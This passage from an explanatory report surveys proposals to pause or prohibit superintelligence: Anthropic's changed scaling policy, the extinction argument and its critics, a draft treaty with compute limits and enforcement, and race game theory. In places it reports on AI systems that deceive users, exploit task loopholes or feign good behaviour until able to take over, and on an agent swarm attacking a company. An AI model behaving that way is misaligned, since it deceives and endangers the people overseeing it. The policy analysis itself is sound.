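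Under Anthropic's old rule, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it, the company would stop training once a model reached the threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Under the new policy, it publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in Time, says Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders both considered the company to be ahead in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

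Anthropic presents this as a collective action problem, in which parties acting sensibly on their own produce a bad result for all. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops, the least careful set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported.

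This argument has some merit, since a pause by one laboratory would not stop the others, and FLI had asked for all of them to stop together for the same reason. But Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation described there had not yet arisen, and it gave up the pledge before it had ever been required to pause. The company also left out its own effect on the race. A developer at the frontier helps set the pace for its rivals, so they might feel less pressure to hurry if it stopped.

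The difficulty of measurement may be the better justification. A rule that requires a company to stop at a precise threshold works badly if its scientists cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. In the new policy, Anthropic admits that it cannot say in detail which tests would show this, and calls instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. That puts more of the burden on the developer, provided that someone independent judges the argument. Anthropic plans outside review of some of its reports, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, has been able to request further reviews.

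Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted if the company that talks most about safety could not keep such a promise. This seems a fair judgement of the pledge, because a commitment to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. However, the pledge had never been quite as firm as its reputation. From October 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, and OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025.

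In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy saying it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. That November it used this freedom to delay its next model, though the policy at the time would also have allowed it to continue.

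## 2025: the proposal to prohibit superintelligence by treaty

The open letter of 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but by late 2025 some campaigners wanted a prohibition that might last for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October FLI began collecting signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in November four MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that would put one into effect.

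### The extinction argument and its critics

The book's claim is conditional: if any company or country builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies can build superintelligence, and several are trying to.
2. They train their models rather than design them, so they cannot choose what such an AI would want.
3. An AI with goals that nobody chose would have no reason to keep people alive. It would kill them to stop them interfering, or as a side effect of using the planet for something else.
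4. People would lose the conflict.
5. They would get no second attempt.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI will change the world quickly. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity, because institutions change slowly. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid change in the wider economy. It applies less well to AI research, where adoption has been fast and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. A slow arrival would not refute the book's claim either, since that claim does not depend on a date.

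Yudkowsky and Soares explain why training gives unpredictable goals by comparing it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a review that developers have advantages evolution lacked, because they can watch a model in a huge range of situations they choose and correct it as they go. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of such corrections. They point out that nobody can adjust a model's weights to give it a particular goal, and that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts.

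The incidents of 2026 bear most directly on this second step. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. The later steps require AIs to have lasting goals of their own, and the attack does not show that these agents had any.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has argued that a superintelligence with strange goals might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Some such concern is plausible because models learn from human writing. Soares answers that the AI would have to care about people in the right way, and that one that merely liked something about them might prefer to replace them with something it liked better. No event so far has tested whether an AI with strange goals would kill people, and the book's near-certainty seems hardest to justify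 on this point.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power in considering who would win. They argue that a clever system would not automatically control money, factories or armies, and that its opponents would have strong AI too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get what it lacks by earning or stealing money, persuading people to work for it and inventing unforeseen weapons. The July attack showed that agents can work together to break into a real company, but defeating every government would be far harder.

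The last step assumes that AI becomes dangerous suddenly. Clara Collier objected in *Asterisk* magazine that the book hardly defends this assumption. If abilities grow gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to take over reveals little about one that is strong enough, especially if the stronger one has reason to behave well until it can win. The incidents of 2026 support Collier's view in one respect, since they happened while people could still respond. But such incidents are useful as warnings only if developers can find the cause and remove it from the next, stronger model.

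Readers who find every step likely may still be far from certain of extinction. If someone gives each of the five steps a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of extinction is 0.95⁵, or 77%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 63% it is about 10%. Yudkowsky has warned that people who multiply probabilities this way tend to set each figure too low. But the case for a halt does not require his confidence. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

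### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI published its appeal on 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is only 30 words long. It begins "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and says that nobody should lift this prohibition before there is both:

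- wide agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control; and
- "strong public buy-in".

The statement had just over 50,000 signatures in an early count in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and 71,390 by late July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The conservative American commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, and Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described their inclusion as an attempt to reach President Trump's supporters.

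Stuart Russell, another signatory, said that the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a moratorium, because development would have to stop until the two conditions were met. The condition about public support goes further than safety, because the public could still refuse even if every scientist were satisfied. FLI's own polling found 64% agreement with the proposal and 5% support for the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

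The thirty-word Statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree and how strong public support must be, or at what point ordinary AI research becomes the development of superintelligence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeated both conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), but a treaty would need much more precise rules.

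### What the draft agreement forbids

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty of 15 articles for governments that have come to share their fears, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. Under Article I, members promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that test to a model that does not exist yet, so in practice the treaty limits training compute. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence.

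| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The proposal has a separate rule for older models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these can be downloaded, so governments could not stop people from running them, but could still prevent large-scale retraining.

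Under Article IV, a developer who wants to train a model in the monitored range must first submit a compute estimate and give officials access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and officials can stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities. They can also grant exceptions to the limits for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

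DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how low the limits are. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The training run used more than three times the compute the draft allows. Pretraining took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. At that pace, the run passed 10²² operations within four hours and would have become illegal on its seventeenth day. The full run would be legal under the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

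Scher and colleagues deliberately chose such a low limit because they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

### Counting chips and checking their use

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only to the extent that they know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Any group of chips in one place, or linked by a fast network, with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The table uses the draft's figures, which assume that chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and are busy half the time.

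| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | No requirement |

The two-year schedule for the smallest clusters conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find and register all of them. After that, governments must update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them for permitted work. Large data centres could stay where they are, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

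Large sites are easy to find, because they use as much power as a town and are visible from satellites. To find small ones, governments would rely more on sales records, interviews and informants. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They therefore reject tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, even if their share of the total shrinks.

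Article VI extends monitoring to chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Any factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them.

Inspectors would also have to check that the registered chips are only running existing models or doing other permitted work. Article VII suggests cameras, power readings and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. It also allows inspectors to slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Chips whose use nobody can verify must be switched off. Safeguards built into the chips might eventually make some inspections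 unnecessary, but by the proposal's estimate, reliable ones would take two to five years to develop.

### Better methods and the limits on research

Even perfect inspections would not stop better methods from weakening a fixed limit, by about threefold a year on the estimate that the draft uses. Forbidden training starts at 100 times the compute at which monitoring starts, so the time needed for better methods to close that gap is:

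3ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After about four years of normal progress, a developer could match a model at today's upper limit in a single week on 16 unregistered chips, without approval. Officials could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

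Their answer is to restrict the research that produces better methods. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train models outside monitored sites or get round the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Under the proposed treaty, officials would forbid some AI research and supervise other work. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden research. Research on AI for a specific purpose, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Article IX would have the United States and China interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The proposal estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are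 critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ about a million.

This is a serious restriction on free inquiry, and the paper calls such limits "controversial and normally a bad idea". It cites American laws on nuclear secrets as a precedent, but whether those laws violate freedom of speech is unsettled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the question.

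The proposal would restrict both compute and research into methods because both make AI more capable, and a limit on only one would leave the other free to advance. That is true, but the forbidden research would be hard to identify because some methods, such as those that make models follow instructions, serve both safety and capability. If officials were slow to approve such methods, the delay would hold up the alignment research that the halt is supposed to leave time for.

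The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could do little to advance research towards superintelligence. Amodei says that models had begun to speed up AI research by the summer of 2026. If so, inspectors would also need to know what people were asking existing models to do. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be harder and more intrusive than detecting a training run, and give this as a reason not to wait.

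### Inspections, sanctions and force

Under Article III, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the agreement's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Together they could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its head could change the limits immediately, but only for 30 days unless the Council approved. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but would create an agency whose 15-member council decides most matters by majority vote.

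This difference matters most when China or the United States is under suspicion. Article X gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but the Council must first agree unanimously to send them, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would have a right to protection and could expect offers of asylum.

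If a country objected to another's conduct, the other would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, make that country give up chips or call for sanctions. Article XII covers any state or group that tries to build superintelligence, including those outside the treaty. Members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would not need permission from the treaty's Council, which would review the action afterwards.

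Enforcing the agreement by force could start a war, and Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes had already divided his own side in 2023. Scher and colleagues reply that force would be a last resort, must stop once the threat is gone and may not serve as a pretext for conquest. They also think that open threats deter better than vague ones. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind states outside the agreement. The draft's legal case is also weak. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack.

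The threat is most believable against a country that cannot hit back. A nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might retaliate despite its earlier promise not to. Whether the United States and China kept to the agreement would therefore depend mainly on whether both still wanted it.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its registered chips and its chip-making machines. The proposal acknowledges that this is hard to enforce and cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

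Critics also worry that governments would use a system for tracking chips and researchers to tighten their control over people. Scher and colleagues accept that it could be abused, but say the present course is worse, because whoever first builds a superintelligence that obeys them could gain unrivalled power. They estimate that this group might number between one and ten people. However, this danger arises only if somebody can build an obedient superintelligence, which is almost impossible with current methods according to the extinction argument. The reply should therefore appeal most to readers who doubt the book. It also doesn't address the risk that a government could start misusing its new powers immediately, whether or not superintelligence was ever possible.

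### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a much shorter text. Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company in London.

| | 2023 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight starts at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Older models above the limit | Nobody may own or use them | People may use them but not retrain them heavily |
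| Chips | States report large concentrations themselves | Inspectors monitor every cluster above 16 H100s |
| Research on better methods | No specific limits | Supervised or forbidden |
| Suspected violations | Report to the UN Security Council | Inspections and sanctions, with force as a last resort |

The 2023 text is stricter about existing models, and would have taken GPT-4 out of service if outside estimates of its training compute are right. Its enforcement provisions are much weaker, because it leaves creating an inspectorate to later negotiations.

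Both drafts forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, but this limit was looser in 2025 than in 2023. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same compute could achieve about nine times as much after two years. Miotti's 2023 draft provided for an annual review in Geneva, where governments could lower the limit. Lowering the limit would leave scientists free to publish, unlike the 2025 draft's research restrictions, but governments would have to keep agreeing to tighter limits as the affected models became cheaper and more useful.

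### Getting in and getting out

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their agreement. As one possible route, they describe six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin to track chips.
2. They set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs.
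3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Scientists and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. People build it safely.

The early stages would be useful even without the later ones, since tracking chips and warning of large training runs would also help with a looser agreement. But these stages do not slow development. If they took five years, governments would reach the fourth stage with far more chips to find and much stronger models already in use.

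The sixth stage has no date. The draft says the halt might last for decades and suggests some conditions for ending it: a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide supervision. The draft leaves the details open. Miotti would let an international agency lift the cap once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

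Scher and colleagues think that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they favor planning for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders can end a long halt early more easily than they can extend a short one. They also reject building human-level AI first and using it to solve alignment, since such AI might be unable to solve the problem quickly or might itself be hard to control. Bostrom prefers to pause at about the point when AI reaches human level, because researchers could then study the real system. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model.

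Stopping development early makes it harder to know when to resume. Researchers could build a record of success only on models below the limit, and by Yudkowsky's own argument, success with weak systems is little evidence of success with strong ones. Someone who applied that argument strictly could therefore reject every proposed proof of safety. Under the draft's voting rules, the United States or China could also block a decision to lift the restrictions indefinitely. The proposal anticipates that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project elsewhere and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first.

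## 2025 and 2026: whether rival states would stop together

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give both the United States and China a veto, so it could work only if both wanted a halt. Many critics doubt that either would. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in October 2025 that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). He cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

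### The race as a game

The race objection can apply even if both sides act in good faith. Suppose superintelligence would give its owner lasting supremacy, worth 100 points, and leave the loser with nothing. The United States and an equally matched rival each decide whether to stop or continue, and a country that continues loses 10 points. If both stop, they stay evenly balanced, which is worth 50 points to each. If both continue, each has an even chance of winning. The American score comes first in each cell of the table.

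| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| United States continues | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

If China stops, the United States gets 90 points by continuing and 50 by stopping. If China continues, the United States gets 40 by continuing and nothing by stopping. The United States therefore does better by continuing, whether or not China stops, and the same is true for China. Both end up with 40 points, when they could have had 50 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it, and a country that stopped alone would give the other the lead.

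This table leaves out the danger a halt is meant to prevent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of losing control of the AI if one country continues, and a 30% chance if both do, because competitors have less time for safety. If control is lost, each country loses 300 points, no matter whose AI it was.

| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 50, 50 | −60, 30 |
| United States continues | 30, −60 | −50, −50 |

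A joint halt is now stable, meaning that neither country would gain by abandoning it while the other kept to it. But the race is stable too, because if China continues, an American halt gives up the chance of winning and removes only a third of the danger.

The result depends on how bad a loss of control would be:

- Below 200 points, each country continues whatever the other does.
- Between 200 and 400 points, each country stops if it is confident enough that the other will stop.
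- Above 400 points, each country stops even if the other continues.

A country that continues alone gains 40 points and raises the risk of a loss of control by 20 percentage points, so it breaks even if a loss of control would subtract 200 points (40 ÷ 0.2). A country that joins a race already under way also gains 40 points but raises the risk by only 10 percentage points, so it breaks even at 400 points (40 ÷ 0.1).

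Between those limits, the decision depends on trust. If the loss is 300 points, the United States should stop if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that China will do the same. At 250 points, it would need to be 60% sure. Inspections could provide that confidence, but they would help less below 200 points, where a government would want to cheat even if it knew its rival was complying.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, takes the opposite view to Pethokoukis. He argues in a RUSI commentary that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. But a government can share his fear of uncontrollable AI and still believe that its own engineers would keep control. It would then see its rival's project as the main danger, which gives it another reason to race.

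### The model of May 2026

Roussel and colleagues work out a more general version of the game, in which a "Frontrunner" and a "Laggard" each choose once between pausing and racing. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0, if the loser ends up equally well off, to 1, if the winner takes everything. A loss of control costs both countries C. The expected payoff for each country is:

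P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the country's own superintelligence would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Both are 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The chance of winning depends on the size of the lead, on who is racing, and on σ, which is higher when the outcome is less predictable. If the countries are evenly matched and σ is 0.1, racing while the rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

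The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for C:

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | W | σ | A joint pause is stable from | A joint pause is the only stable outcome from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

A joint pause becomes easier when the winner gains less or the race is less predictable. A government with a C of 1.6 that faced certain defeat would accept up to a 38% risk of catastrophe to gamble on victory instead. Any more cautious government would keep to a joint pause with an equal rival that it trusted. To pause while that rival raced, a government would have to refuse risks above about 10%. Most governments would probably refuse a 38% risk of catastrophe even to escape defeat, so a joint pause looks more feasible in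 this model than the race objection suggests.

A large lead makes agreement harder, because the country behind has little chance of winning unless it races. With a 90% chance of winning, the leader would pause regardless of its rival once C reached about 1, but the laggard would keep racing until C reached 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between those two values "Subversion". On these numbers, China would be harder to persuade than the United States, although American critics of a halt mostly worry that the United States would lose its lead.

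The game's results depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Those surveys give good reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't establish a figure of 15%, and states would act on the risk that their presidents and generals believe they face. If these leaders put the risk of racing at 5%, C would have to reach 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a joint pause between equals became stable.

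The model's main weakness is that even when both countries "pause", one of them still wins and builds a superintelligence, which is then certain to be safe. A real moratorium would leave both countries without one, and nobody could be sure that the AI they eventually built would be safe. The treatment of σ is also odd, because Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, yet in their formula the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds.

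Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The model has only two countries, and neither can choose a middle course, such as continuing with more safety work. Both know who is ahead and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The model leaves out elections, and the race ends with the first superintelligence. They expect that extra competitors would make a pause harder to sustain, while uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. Because each country chooses only once, it can't resume work when it catches its rival cheating. The model therefore underrates a treaty with good inspections, which would let the betrayed country restart before it had fallen far behind.

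Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

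Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that states would keep to a moratorium, because armies want the same abilities that would justify one, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think the threat of sabotage can restrain states instead. A government that saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead could tamper with the rival's training runs, then attack the power supply of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each side knows this, so neither tries to pull far ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It advises governments to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack and to build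 large data centres away from cities.

This kind of deterrence can work even on leaders who don't fear losing control of AI. Suppose that in the first of the two games above, a wrecked project leaves both countries evenly balanced, with the racing country's 10 points wasted. Continuing alone then earns 90 points if the project survives and 40 if it doesn't. A country would be better off stopping only if its rival had more than an 80% chance of wrecking the project.

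That is a demanding standard, mainly because the rival must recognise the danger in time. A training run that will produce a decisive advantage may look much like the one before it, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A government that waits for proof may strike too late, but acting sooner may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. A saboteur also has to strike first, while nuclear deterrence lets each side wait until it is attacked. Even then, sabotage only delays the work, because the victim can rebuild in a bunker or spread it over many sites.

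Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that this balance already existed in 2025. American laboratories then trained several stronger generations of models. This is consistent with the theory if the Chinese government did not see those training runs as a bid for dominance, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

### What the two governments have said

In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Officials from the two countries had already held one such meeting, in Geneva in 2024.

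On 12 September Amodei published his essay on slowing down, which called for cooperating with China and also for denying it advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both objected to the attempt to contain China, but neither is quoted as saying whether China would slow down if American companies did. Trump said that efforts to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

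Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two governments published almost identical statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but they set no limit on development. The American text calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI of any kind, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

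Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026), quoting the Chinese foreign ministry, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should use their strengths rather than put up barriers against each other. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the ministry added on 28 September that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. A treaty could fit that position, but the position does not commit China to stop training stronger models.

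Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

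Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen Xi also told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent did not mention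 a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the leaders' meeting served as the exchange due by November.

### What observers infer

Analysts interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American broadcaster VOA, expected the dialogue to remain narrow. They thought the two governments might agree on how to report incidents but not on comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.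 Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

An incident channel could affect a later decision to stop, though it does not itself slow anyone down. Reports of near-disasters might persuade both governments that a loss of control is more likely than they had thought, and a record of honest reporting would give each some reason to trust the other. Scher and colleagues put similar exchanges in the early stages of their route to a treaty. The channel could also fail the first time there is a serious accident, since a government that reports it also reveals what its models can do.

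Two explanations fit how the two governments have behaved so far. Leaders may want to win the race whatever the other side does, or they may prefer a joint halt but not trust each other to keep it. Either would lead to a race, and either is compatible with talks about incidents. A serious offer of a halt with inspections would help show which explanation is right, but neither government has publicly made one.

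Estimates of how far behind China is vary, partly because they measure different things. The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which is roughly consistent with Amodei's estimate of a year or less. The Korea Times reported that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. McGuire judged that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

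Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. If the restrictions widen the American lead, they should make it safer for the United States to slow down alone. By the reasoning of Roussel and colleagues, they should also make China less willing to join a halt.

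## 2025 and 2026: moratoria on building data centres

By October 2026, American cities and counties had more than 300 moratoria on new data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The moratoria restrict buildings and power connections, but developers can still train any model on the chips they already have.

Local governments target data centres because they already control land use. A five-member council can stop a data centre with an ordinary zoning rule and three votes, without having to define a dangerous AI model. Many supporters of moratoria do not object to AI research. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November 2026 after promising a moratorium, said she did not hate data centres but hated "the way they are taking advantage of Texas", according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants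 Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026). A quieter data centre that covered its own costs might satisfy such voters, but not people who fear losing control of AI.

### Bills, water, noise, land and jobs

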